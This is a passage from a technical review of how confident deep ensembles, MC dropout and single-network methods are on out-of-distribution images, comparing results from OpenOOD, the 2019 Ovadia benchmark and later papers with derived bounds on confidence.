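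In the third experiment, they split the ImageNet photo collection into dogs, which the network learned to classify, and everything else. Uncertainty on the non-dog photographs improved as the ensemble grew. The experiment did not include dropout, and its unknown classes vary in their distance from the training data. For example, a photograph of a wolf is much closer than one of a teapot.

### What the charts reveal about high confidence

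An entropy histogram can show roughly how many predictions have a confidence above 0.9. With ten classes, any prediction with an entropy below 0.325 has a confidence above 0.9, and any prediction with an entropy above 0.545 has a confidence below 0.9. Between these values, the confidence can be above or below 0.9, depending on how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes. Dropout's peak near zero therefore consists of predictions with a confidence well above 0.9, but the paper doesn't report how many there are.

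Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also mixed digits with letters and measured accuracy only on images whose predictions exceeded a chosen confidence threshold. Every letter counts as an error, so confident predictions on letters lower the accuracy. Dropout's accuracy was low even at high thresholds, while the ensemble was much more robust.

Such a curve also contains information about the share of unknown images above the threshold. Suppose there are r unknown images for every known one. Let k be the share of known images above the threshold, a the accuracy on those images, and u the share of unknown images above it. The overall accuracy A above the threshold is then

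A = ak / (k + ru), which gives u = (k/r)(a/A − 1).

If the mix is half digits and half letters, and the network is right and confident on nearly every digit, 80% accuracy above the threshold means a quarter of the letters passed it. If all the letters passed, the accuracy would be 50%.

Two other papers from this period found ensembles overconfident on this kind of test. *TRADI* (2019), which proposes a competing method, found this for both deep ensembles and dropout on NotMNIST, and *Towards Consistent Predictive Confidence through Fitted Ensembles* (Kardan, Sharma and Stanley, 2021) found it for conventional 50-member ensembles. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) mixed MNIST with images of clothing and found that ensembles of 5 to 50 networks were more accurate than a single network at the same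 confidence. This is compatible with the other two results, because an ensemble can be better than a single network and still be overconfident.

Mean confidence is available for single networks. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) reports that an MNIST network had a mean confidence of 92% on NotMNIST and 87% on black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs. The earlier bounds imply that at least 15% of the NotMNIST images had a confidence above 0.9, allowing for rounding. The AUROC on the same images was 85%, so the network separated letters from digits fairly well despite its high confidence on the letters.

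### A direct count from 2018

In one experiment, *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the anchored ensemble, trained small, fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and tested them on CIFAR-10 photographs, MNIST digits and two kinds of noise. The table gives the percentage of predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Familiar clothing | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Noise |
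|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, with weight penalty | 66.0 | 14.3 | 16.0 | 36.4 |
| Five networks, with weight penalty | 63.4 | 11.5 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| Five networks, no penalty | 73.3 | 30.1 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| Five networks, anchored | 63.1 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 0.6 |

The first two rows show the effect of averaging most fairly, because both use the same penalty on large weights. Averaging cut the share of near-certain predictions by more than half on digits and noise, but by only a fifth on photographs. An average confidence of 0.9 is possible only if all five networks favour the same type of clothing, so they must have agreed on at least 11.5% of the photographs.

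On the photographs, the training method affected confidence more than averaging did. The ensemble trained without the weight penalty was highly confident on 30.1% of them, twice the share for the single network trained with it. Someone who compared only those two rows might conclude that ensembles make overconfidence worse.

These networks had fairly low confidence even on familiar images. The single network reached a confidence of 0.9 on only two thirds of them and was right on 86.8% of its test images. In another experiment in the paper, a much larger single network trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 54% of MNIST digits. The share of one in nine is therefore a poor guide to ensembles of larger networks.

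A third experiment trained networks to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then tested them on Reuters news texts. Averaging five networks with the weight penalty lowered the share of high-confidence predictions from 11.9% to 5.1%. With only two classes, a confidence of 0.9 is comparatively easy to reach.

### The 2019 benchmark

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared seven methods on images, text and advertising data: single networks with and without temperature scaling, MC dropout, ensembles of ten networks, stochastic variational inference (SVI, the approach behind Bayes-by-Backprop), and versions of dropout and SVI that affect only the last layer. Most of the benchmark uses shifted data, such as blurred photographs that still have a correct label, but several tests use inputs that belong to none of the training classes.

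Ovadia and colleagues trained LeNet on MNIST digits and tested it on NotMNIST letters, using 300 runs per image for dropout. Most methods had very low entropy and high confidence on the letters. SVI was the clear exception, with higher entropy, but it was the least accurate method on the digits.

The 2019 statement sounds very different from the 2017 result, partly because the 2017 paper showed that an ensemble is more uncertain than dropout, while the 2019 statement describes how confident most methods are in absolute terms. The choice of network probably explains little of the difference, since Ovadia and colleagues also tried a fully connected network and saw similar trends across their measures. The 2017 experiments included adversarial training, but the ensembles without it also became more uncertain as they grew.

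**CIFAR-10 and SVHN.** Ovadia and colleagues used ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, with 128 dropout runs per image. The single network with temperature scaling had the highest entropy on house numbers, though the ensemble's was also high. The researchers fitted the scaling constant on held-out images from the training distribution. If a network is overconfident on those images, the constant lowers its confidence on all inputs, so its entropy on house numbers can rise even if it does not distinguish them from its training images. Both last-layer methods did worse than the ordinary single network.

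**Newsgroup posts and unrelated sentences.** For the text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence, to sort posts from ten internet discussion groups by topic. The single network was right on 95.5% of test posts. They then tested it on posts from ten other groups and on text from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a general collection. They used ten ensemble members but only five dropout runs per text.

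Most methods had the highest entropy on the unrelated text, less on posts from the other groups and the least on familiar topics. Dropout separated familiar from unfamiliar text more clearly than the single network did. When the researchers mixed the familiar posts with unrelated text, the ensemble had by far the best accuracy at a given confidence. The last-layer versions of dropout and SVI gave more confident wrong answers than the single network.

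The text results are the most favourable to ensembles in the benchmark, but we can't infer much from them about ReLU networks far from their data. An LSTM's hidden values always lie between −1 and 1, which keeps its logits bounded. Its inputs are also words from a fixed vocabulary, so this test has no equivalent of moving ever farther along a ray.

**Bacterial DNA.** An appendix describes a test with DNA sequences from 10 known and 60 unknown types of bacteria. The ensemble was again the best method, and dropout did better than temperature scaling. But when the ensemble's confidence was at least 0.9, its accuracy was below 65%. Its accuracy on known bacteria was about 80% overall and presumably no lower among these confident predictions. The share of unknown bacteria among them, 1 − A/a in the notation above, would then be at least 1 − 0.65/0.8, or about 19%. The ensemble of ten therefore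 made many confident errors, although unknown bacteria are hardly "far" from known ones.

The paper's tables cover only shifted data, so they don't give the share of letters or house numbers predicted with confidence above 0.9. The code release, *uq benchmark 2019*, includes the class probabilities for each test image from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, with five independently trained versions of each. Its description mentions off-distribution variants. If these include NotMNIST and SVHN, a short script could count these predictions for every method without training any models.

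### A rerun from 2026

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained new networks instead of analysing the released predictions. They followed the 2019 procedure for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but with a larger network (ResNet-18), shorter training and only four ensemble members or dropout runs. They repeated everything with five random seeds.

The mean confidence on SVHN is missing from their results, but the mean entropy H limits it. With ten classes, the mean confidence m must satisfy

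1 − H/(2 ln 2) ≤ m and H ≤ −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m) + (1 − m) ln 9.

The first condition gives the lowest possible mean and the second the highest. The fourth column of the table shows the resulting range.

| Method | Entropy, real images | Entropy, SVHN | Possible mean confidence, SVHN | AUROC, SVHN | FPR@95, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.073 | 0.480 | 65–91% | 89.3% | 31.8% |
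| MC dropout | 0.120 | 0.608 | 56–89% | 88.4% | 32.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.136 | 0.829 | 40–83% | 92.4% | 19.9% |

The ensemble's entropy was much higher than the single network's, but only 36% of the maximum of 2.30. Its mean confidence was at least four times the ideal 10%. The two models' confidence ranges overlap, so they don't show how much averaging lowered the confidence.

The ensemble also mistook fewer house-number images for in-distribution ones than the single network did, and the 95% confidence intervals for their FPR@95 do not overlap. But in the infinite-features paper, averaging made FPR@95 worse on the same pair of datasets. The 2026 result is stronger evidence because it covers five seeds. Dropout raised the entropy, but its AUROC and FPR@95 were about the same as the single network's, so it did not improve separation.

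The ensemble's entropy shows only that at most 84% of house numbers had a confidence above 0.9. Its FPR@95 suggests a much lower limit of 19.9%, which holds if the threshold that accepts 95% of real images was 0.9 or lower. The threshold was probably that low, because the ensemble's confidence on real images closely matched its accuracy of 95.2%, and such a classifier usually gives more than 5% of real images a confidence below 0.9.

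Zamyatin and colleagues also measured how much of the entropy came from disagreement, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the same quantity as the mutual information described earlier. On SVHN, it was 0.277 for the ensemble and 0.122 for dropout. Subtracting the ensemble's value from its total entropy leaves an average of 0.552 for its individual members, compared with 0.480 for the single network. Disagreement therefore accounted for about four fifths of the ensemble's extra entropy over the single network.

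The rest came from the members being less certain than the single network, which is odd if they were trained the same way. On SVHN, the difference could be chance. But on real images, the average member had an entropy of 0.099, while the single network's was 0.073, with a margin of error of only 0.005. Some detail of the training or implementation may have made the members less confident, so averaging might not fully explain the ensemble's result.

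Zamyatin and colleagues describe training the network without dropout and turning dropout on only for testing. Normally, dropout is also active during training, so that the network learns to work with missing units. Their dropout figures may therefore not apply to networks trained in the usual way.

Their paper is mainly about BatchEnsemble, a method that needs fewer computing resources and whose members share most of their weights. The members were so similar that their disagreement on SVHN was only 0.010, and the ensemble's entropy of 0.495 was almost the same as the single network's. In a smaller experiment on MNIST, the members also made nearly identical predictions on images of clothing, whereas separately trained networks disagreed substantially.

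The rerun did not include temperature scaling, so it leaves open whether a rescaled single network would still have higher entropy than an ensemble.

### Corrupted images are a different test

The 2019 benchmark is best known for showing that ensembles handle blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images better than other methods. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of corruption at five strengths and measured calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy). On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the median error was 3.7 percentage points for the ensemble, 3.4 for dropout and 12.7 for the single network. The ensemble was clearly better calibrated than dropout on the more damaging corruptions. Its upper-quartile error was 11.0 points, compared with 17.4 for dropout and 18.0 for temperature scaling.

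However, a classifier may still label a blurred dog correctly most of the time, in which case fairly high confidence is appropriate. A method can then improve its calibration by becoming more accurate as well as by becoming less confident. None of the CIFAR-10 classes is correct for a house number, so the classifier's accuracy on house numbers is zero and its calibration error equals its mean confidence.

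In the 2026 figures, a single set of trained ensembles had a calibration error of 0.7 points on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 20.6 points on the most heavily corrupted ones. On house numbers, it would be at least 40 points, by the lower bound in the table above. These ensembles had the lowest error of the methods tested on corrupted images, but they were still far too confident on images that belonged to none of their classes.

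The ranking of methods can also change, so doing well on corrupted photographs does not reliably predict which method will be least confident on unrelated ones. In the 2019 results, temperature scaling was much worse calibrated than the ensemble on heavily corrupted images but had higher entropy on house numbers. On MNIST, SVI did better than the ensemble both on shifted digits and on letters.

The same caution applies to the popular advice that five networks are enough. Ovadia and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs with increasing amounts of blur. They found that five networks gave most of the improvement in Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Snoek and Nado (2020) also recommend about five networks when discussing dataset shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Google's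 summary of the benchmark.

The Brier score needs a correct answer, so this test could not include house numbers or letters. On blurred photographs, good members tend to agree on the true class, and adding more members soon makes little difference. Inputs far from the training data have no true class for members to agree on. The earlier calculation shows that if members chose at random, doubling the ensemble from five to ten would lower the mean confidence from about 36% to 27.5%.

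## What do the far splits of later image benchmarks show?

Later benchmarks divide OOD images into a near group, which has new classes but looks familiar, and a far group of digits, textures or scenes. On the far groups, deep ensembles score about one to four AUROC points higher than single networks, while MC dropout scores within two points above or below single networks. AUROC measures how well a method separates in-distribution images from OOD ones, and the benchmarks almost never report the confidence values. The newest large comparison, from 2026, ranks images by disagreement between ensemble members instead of by confidence.

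### How the benchmarks divide near from far

In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran 35 methods on several training sets using shared code. Their near images differ from the training data only in their classes, while their far images also differ clearly in style or subject. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the photographs in CIFAR-100 are near and handwritten digits are far. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) revised the near and far lists in *OpenOOD v1.5*.

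| Training set | Far datasets in 2022 | Far datasets in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Textures, Places365 | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures | iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, Textures |

Textures contains pictures of surfaces and patterns, Places365 has scenes, iNaturalist has wild plants and animals, and OpenImage-O is a varied collection of photographs.

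The benchmark's second version moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O from ImageNet's near group to its far group. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to define distance by meaning across ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. High scores on the far group are therefore partly a result of how the group was chosen, and it contains ordinary photographs that look much like the training images. The criterion is different for MNIST, where the 2022 version counts letters and clothing as near because their backgrounds resemble those of the digits, and counts only textures and photographs as far.

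Both versions also removed 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. Otherwise, a network that correctly recognised a truck in a street scene with high confidence would be counted as overconfident. The 2023 version excluded the resized copies of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet that many older papers used, because visible artefacts made them trivial to detect.

### Ensembles and dropout in OpenOOD

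Only the 2022 version has results for both averaging methods. The table gives its AUROC in percent.

| Training set | Split | Single network | Temperature scaling | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Near | 91.5 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| MNIST | Far | 98.5 | 98.7 | 97.1 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 86.9 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 89.6 | 91.0 | 90.4 | 93.2 |
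| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.1 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.6 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.7 |

The networks were LeNet for MNIST and ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets. Yang and colleagues trained each method once and don't state the number of ensemble members or dropout runs. They did not use ImageNet to test methods that need their own training.

The main results of the 2023 version include neither MC dropout nor a deep ensemble. Its "MCD" is a two-branch network trained with outliers, not MC dropout, and its "MDSEns" is a distance score computed from one network, not a deep ensemble. Its baseline, a single ResNet-18, had a far AUROC of 90.7% on CIFAR-10 and 77.8% on CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points across three training runs. If the 2022 networks varied as little, the ensemble's gains of more than three points on the CIFAR far groups are unlikely to be due to chance,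 but dropout's gain of 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 could be.

CIFAR-100 is the exception, because its far images were harder to separate than its near ones. This was true of the single network, dropout and the ensemble in 2022, and of the single network again in 2023. The far images do differ more from the training data in the network's hidden values. In the 2023 results, a score based on the distance between an image's hidden values and those of the training images had an AUROC of 80.2% on the near group and 82.4% on the far group. The AUROC for the same networks' confidence fell from 80.3% on the near group to 77.8% on the far group.

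Other remedies were more effective than averaging. On CIFAR-100's far group, temperature scaling beat the ensemble without training any extra networks, although it benefited from a constant that the researchers chose to give the best AUROC on validation images. In the 2023 version, its advantage over the single network on that group shrank to one point. A single network trained with LogitNorm, which stops the overall size of the logits from influencing training, had an AUROC of 96.7% on CIFAR-10's far group in both versions.

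The MNIST ensemble could have reached its far AUROC of 99.4% without having low confidence on the far inputs. The MNIST ensemble in the infinite-features paper also separated grey photographs from digits very well, yet its mean confidence on the photographs was 72.7%.

### The 2026 comparison

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods using three random seeds. Their ensemble averaged ten networks, and their MC dropout averaged 100 runs, each with half the units switched off. The base network was ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The far group for ImageNet was Textures and iNaturalist.

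The comparison also covers three methods that try to do as well as an ensemble using only one network. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) limits how much each layer can distort distances and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) measures the distance from an image's hidden values to each class's centre. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) fits a Gaussian to each class's hidden values and checks how well a new image's hidden values fit those Gaussians.

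| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.2 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| MC dropout | 83.8 | 89.4 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.1 | 92.8 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Credal wrapper | 91.8 | 95.2 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| SNGP | 84.7 | 88.4 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| DUQ | 85.7 | 90.2 | – | – |
| DDU | 89.9 | 93.5 | 68.1 | 79.8 |

The ensemble again beat the single network in every column, but its lead on CIFAR-10's far group was only 1.6 points, and the single network's result there has a margin of 1.4 points. Dropout gave no meaningful improvement, and on the near CIFAR-10 images it was 3.4 points worse than the single network.

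The ensemble and dropout are scored by mutual information. Like the variance score in Meinke and Hein's dropout tests, it is zero whenever the members' predictions are identical, whether they are all certain or all undecided, so the figures don't show how confident the methods are. Comparisons with a single network also change both the method and the score, because mutual information measures disagreement between members and a single network has none.

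The credal wrapper shows how much the choice of score matters, because it uses the same ten trained networks as the ensemble. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives, and considers every prediction within those ranges. Its uncertainty score is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy such a prediction could have. One dissenting member can widen the range a great deal, even though it contributes only a tenth of an average. On the far CIFAR-10 images, changing the score added 2.4 points, more than going from one network to ten did.

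Disagreement is also uninformative when the members are too alike. Hofman and colleagues tested a "subensemble", which needs less compute because its ten members share all but the last layer. Its AUROC on far CIFAR-10 images was 49.8%, about chance, even though it performed well on real CIFAR-10 images.

All ten members of the ImageNet ensemble started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of 20 further epochs of training. The ensemble still gained 4.1 points on the far group. Networks trained from separate random starts, as in a usual deep ensemble, might disagree more, but training ten of them on ImageNet takes a lot of compute.

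On ImageNet, the choice of network or score seems to matter at least as much as averaging. A single pretrained ResNet-50 had a far AUROC of 85.2% in OpenOOD v1.5, against 77.9% here. The v1.5 far group also contains OpenImage-O, but this can't explain the gap. If the v1.5 network had averaged only 77.9% on the other two datasets, it would have needed 99.9% on OpenImage-O to reach its overall score.

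### CIFAR networks and house numbers

Papers that introduce single-network methods often use an ensemble as the standard to beat, and test CIFAR networks on SVHN. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), which introduced DUQ, reports an AUROC of 94.1% for an ensemble of ten CIFAR-10 networks and 94.2% for an ensemble of 15. A related test mixed CIFAR-10 images with SVHN house numbers and let the classifier reject the images it was least sure about. DUQ and an ensemble of five had very similar accuracy on the rest.

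Ensemble AUROCs on house numbers have since stayed fairly close to these across research groups, in the low to mid nineties for CIFAR-10 and about 83% for CIFAR-100. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) reports 94.7% for ten CIFAR-10 networks and 83.2% for ten CIFAR-100 networks. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports 82.9% for its CIFAR-100 ensemble and 89.6% for DDU. The 2026 rerun of the Ovadia benchmark reports 92.4% for a CIFAR-10 ensemble with only four members. The ensembles in the infinite-features paper had a mean confidence on house numbers of 59.7% when trained on CIFAR-10 and 44.7% when trained on CIFAR-100.

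Comparisons disagree on whether one network can replace an ensemble. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, rates SNGP as equal to a deep ensemble at detection. In the 2026 comparison by Hofman and colleagues, SNGP scored 4.4 points below the ensemble on far CIFAR-10 images and 5.3 points below it on ImageNet, and was worse than an ordinary single network on both. Differences in implementation could explain the discrepancy. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), which introduced SNGP, used a Wide ResNet with its own learning rate and a longer training schedule for the CIFAR tests, while Hofman and colleagues used ResNet-18 and scored SNGP by the disagreement between 100 random draws.

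DDU's results are less uniform. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) tested it on three architectures and averaged the results over 25 runs, far more than is usual in this field. In the 2026 figures, it was slightly better than the ensemble on the far CIFAR-10 images but ten points worse on the near ImageNet ones. A method that measures distance from the training data can be good at detecting far inputs, such as textures, but still miss near ones, such as a new breed of dog.

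### Noise is mostly missing

The far groups in both OpenOOD versions contain no noise or scaled inputs. Some papers on single-network methods include noise. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), the longer paper on SNGP, reports that SNGP trained on CIFAR-10, with confidence as the score, had an AUROC of 99.9% on random Gaussian noise and 95.9% on textures.

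The one relevant ensemble result in the 2022 nonparametric paper is for CIFAR-100 networks tested on a set labelled "Smooth", presumably smoothed noise. The ensemble's AUROC was 83.7%, compared with 97.1% for DDU. In 2019, Meinke and Hein's CIFAR-100 ensemble scored 67.5% on smoothed noise. The images and the training probably differed, so the gap doesn't show that ensembles improved, but it is another sign that results on noise are unstable.

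Suitable test images already exist for ImageNet. NINCO, one of the near datasets, comes with 17 sets of 400 synthetic images each, designed to expose particular weaknesses in detectors. The near and far averages do not include these sets.

### What these scores imply about confidence

An FPR@95 value gives the share of confident predictions only if the threshold is known. Neither OpenOOD paper reports its thresholds, and both give their FPR@95 values only in online spreadsheets.

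The two versions also define FPR@95 in opposite ways. The positive class was real images in 2022, as in the other experiments described here, but OOD images in 2023. Under the 2023 definition, an FPR@95 of 40% means that a detector has to reject 40% of the real images to catch 95% of the OOD images. FPR@95 values from the two versions are therefore not comparable, although the AUROC is the same under both definitions.

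The AUROC does limit how many OOD images can have high confidence, provided that confidence was the score. Let k be the share of real images above some confidence threshold and u the share of OOD images above it. Each of those OOD images outranks the remaining 1 − k of the real images, so an AUROC of A requires

A ≤ 1 − u(1 − k), which gives u ≤ (1 − A)/(1 − k).

If the 2022 ensemble's score was confidence, its AUROC of 93.2% on the far images for CIFAR-10 means that at most 14% of them had higher confidence than the median real image. For CIFAR-100, the limit is 39%. The bound is much weaker at a fixed confidence of 0.9. If 90% of the real CIFAR-10 images were above that level, anywhere from none to 68% of the far images could have been above it too.

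One earlier benchmark did plot the confidences. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested CIFAR networks on near and far images, comparing a single network, a deep ensemble and outlier exposure. The ensemble detected far images better than the single network did. On near images, the two were about equally confident, and the ensemble was slightly more confident than it was on real images that it misclassified. The ensemble still separated near images from real ones better than the single network did, because it was more confident on the real images.

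Averaging can't explain the higher confidence on real images, so the ensemble's members were probably more confident than the single network, as in the uniform-noise experiment on the CIFAR datasets. The result still shows that an ensemble can separate known from unknown images better without being less confident on the unknown ones.

There is recent evidence of high confidence from MC dropout outside the standard benchmarks. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trained networks on images of white blood cells and of the protein deposits found in Alzheimer's disease, then tested them on other datasets. Both the single network and MC dropout (ten runs, with 20% of units switched off) had low entropy on OOD images, which the researchers interpret as overconfidence. SNGP had higher entropy. The entropy plots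 do not show what share of predictions had a confidence near one.

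## Do more members, larger networks or other architectures lower the confidence?

Adding members lowers an ensemble's confidence only if the new members disagree with the old ones. In a 2021 experiment, an ensemble of 50 networks trained on digits was still more than 95% confident on roughly a third of the letters it was given. Wider networks agree more with each other, and they were probably also more confident on images of clothing. MC dropout's uncertainty stays low in some regions far from the data, and extra runs are unlikely to change this. Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, can keep confidence from approaching 100% as inputs are scaled up, but confidence may still level off at a high value.

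### Fifty networks trained on digits

Kardan and colleagues trained 50 convolutional networks on MNIST and tested them on the letters of NotMNIST. The ensemble was over 95% confident on about 34% of the letters. They describe this as all 50 networks being over 95% confident, but they compare it with another method's combined output, so the figure most likely refers to the networks' average.

For the average to be this high, at least 46 of the 50 networks must have predicted the same digit for each of these letters, because a network that predicts a different digit gives the ensemble's top digit a probability of at most 0.5.

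Some of these predictions are understandable, since an I looks like a 1. But NotMNIST contains the letters A to J in roughly equal numbers, so even if every I received a confident prediction, about 24% of the test images were other letters classified with more than 95% confidence.

The training method may also have contributed. Kardan and colleagues used no penalty on large weights. In the 2018 count on photographs, five networks without this penalty made near-certain predictions almost three times as often as five networks with it. The test on letters didn't include a single network or a smaller ensemble for comparison, so it doesn't show how much using 50 networks lowered the confidence.

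They repeated the experiment, training on house numbers and using CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar images. This time they judged the ensemble successful overall, although it still gave many photographs high-confidence predictions.

### Why more members stop helping

Let q(c) be the average probability that networks give to class c for one input, taken over every network that a given training procedure could produce from all possible random starts. As an ensemble grows, its averaged probabilities approach q, so its confidence approaches the largest value of q(c) across classes.

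On average over random starts, adding a member lowers the ensemble's confidence or leaves it unchanged. This follows from applying the earlier inequality between an ensemble and its members to the smaller ensembles formed by leaving out one member. But the expected confidence never falls below the largest q(c). If 95% of possible networks are certain that an image shows a 3, the ensemble's confidence will be around 0.95 whether it has five members or 5,000.

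Adding members lowers the confidence most when the networks' predictions are close to random. If each member picked one of ten classes at random, the mean confidence would fall from about 36% with five members to about 17% with 50. The predictions of the 50 networks in the MNIST experiment were clearly not random on the letters where they agreed.

### Taking the minimum instead of the average

Kardan and colleagues propose an alternative, the fitted ensemble, which reduced the share of letters classified with confidence above 95% from about 34% to about 15.5%. It used 25 networks, in five groups of five, instead of 50.

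In each group, one network classifies the ten digits, and the other four classify pairs of digits, each using different pairs. For example, one has the classes {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7} and {8, 9}, while another has {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8} and {9, 0}. An image of a 3 is also an image of "2 or 3" and of "3 or 4", so the probability of 3 should not exceed the probability of either pair. The method averages the five networks that share each task, then gives each digit the lowest of five averaged probabilities, its own and those of the four pairs that contain it.

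If the ordinary networks give 3 a probability of 0.98 but the networks for one set of pairs give "2 or 3" only 0.40, the result is 0.40. A single low value among five would affect an average much less.

The fitted ensemble also correctly rejected about 15% of the letters, whereas the ordinary ensemble was never completely unsure. This comparison is a little unfair. The fitted ensemble's lowest probabilities don't have to add up to one, so its score can fall to zero, while an ordinary ensemble's confidence on ten classes cannot go below 0.1.

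The lower scores didn't reduce accuracy on MNIST, which was 99.70% for the fitted ensemble and 99.65% for an ordinary ensemble of five. A smaller version of the method lowered confidence on real photographs from ImageNet. Its mean confidence on correctly classified images was 74.7%, compared with 85.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two.

### Networks with different designs

If similar networks make similar mistakes, ensemble members with different designs might disagree more. Kardan and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with two ensembles of two networks each. One had two identical DenseNets, convolutional networks whose layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers. The other had two published DenseNets of different sizes, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161.

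The far inputs were textures, SVHN house numbers and two kinds of noise. In Rademacher noise, each value is randomly one of two numbers. All values in the table are percentages.

| Far inputs | AUROC, single network | AUROC, same design | AUROC, different designs | FPR@95, same design | FPR@95, different designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rademacher noise | 67.1 | 89.9 | 87.4 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 66.7 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
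| Textures | 72.5 | 76.7 | 76.5 | 80.7 | 78.3 |
| SVHN | 40.2 | 37.7 | 97.3 | 96.8 | 15.6 |

The single network has the same design as the members of the first ensemble. Using different designs made almost no difference on noise or textures but a very large difference on house numbers. Kardan and colleagues suggest that mixing architectures can be an advantage. However, the two published networks were also deeper and more accurate, and the comparison doesn't include their individual scores. One of them may have separated house numbers from photographs well on its own.

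On noise, the ensembles had a fairly good AUROC but a very high FPR@95. They were more confident on nearly all the noise images than on the least certain 5% of real photographs, but less confident than on most of the other photographs. This suggests that they gave all the noise images similar confidences, as with uniform noise on CIFAR-100.

### Do larger networks agree more?

Kirsch (2024) argues in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that disagreement between members collapses as networks get larger. His evidence includes ensembles of ten fully connected networks trained on MNIST and tested on images of clothing. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the widest were 128 times wider.

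The table compares clothing with digits. Each gap is the mean on clothing minus the mean on digits, with disagreement measured by mutual information.

| Width | Disagreement gap | Entropy gap | AUROC, disagreement | AUROC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 0.188 | 0.482 | 82.4% | 83.3% |
| × 2 | 0.194 | 0.420 | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| × 8 | 0.144 | 0.329 | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| × 32 | 0.099 | 0.285 | 84.7% | 85.1% |
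| × 128 | 0.100 | 0.275 | 84.8% | 85.1% |

Wider networks were slightly better at separating clothing from digits, even though both gaps shrank by almost half. Again, better detection did not require lower confidence on the unfamiliar images.

The entropy gap fell by 0.207 between the narrowest and widest networks. Unless entropy on digits rose, entropy on clothing fell by at least this much. An ensemble's entropy is the sum of its members' disagreement and their average entropy. Less disagreement accounts for 0.088 of the fall, and the larger part, 0.119, came from the individual networks becoming more certain.

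Kirsch doesn't report confidence, but entropy limits how high or low the mean confidence can be. If the entropies use natural logarithms and the mean entropy on digits was at most 0.1 at both widths, the mean confidence on clothing was between 58% and 91% for the narrowest ensemble and between 73% and 96% for the widest.

His other main experiment provides no evidence about a change in confidence. He trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10, divided them into equal groups and measured how much the groups disagreed on SVHN house numbers. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, the disagreement fell, because averaging within each group hid the differences between its members, and detection based on it became somewhat worse. The average over all 24 networks is the same however they are grouped, so the full ensemble's confidence on every house number did not change.

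Kirsch suggests that something similar happens inside a wide network, whose many units might act like an ensemble that has already been averaged. To test this, he selected ten parts of a single wide MNIST network, training the selection to make the parts differ while still classifying digits well. The parts recovered much of the disagreement seen among the members of a normal ensemble. He acknowledges that this result fits his explanation but doesn't prove it.

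He also points to theory about infinitely wide networks, in which he expects disagreement to vanish completely. The standard formula doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, give the output of an infinitely wide network after training on squared error as

f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)) + f₀(x),

where X and Y are the training inputs and targets, f₀ is the network's output before training, and Θ measures how strongly training on one input affects the output for another. At a training point, the terms with f₀ cancel and every network gives the correct target. Elsewhere they generally don't cancel, so networks with different random starts can still disagree.

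### Agreement with little training data

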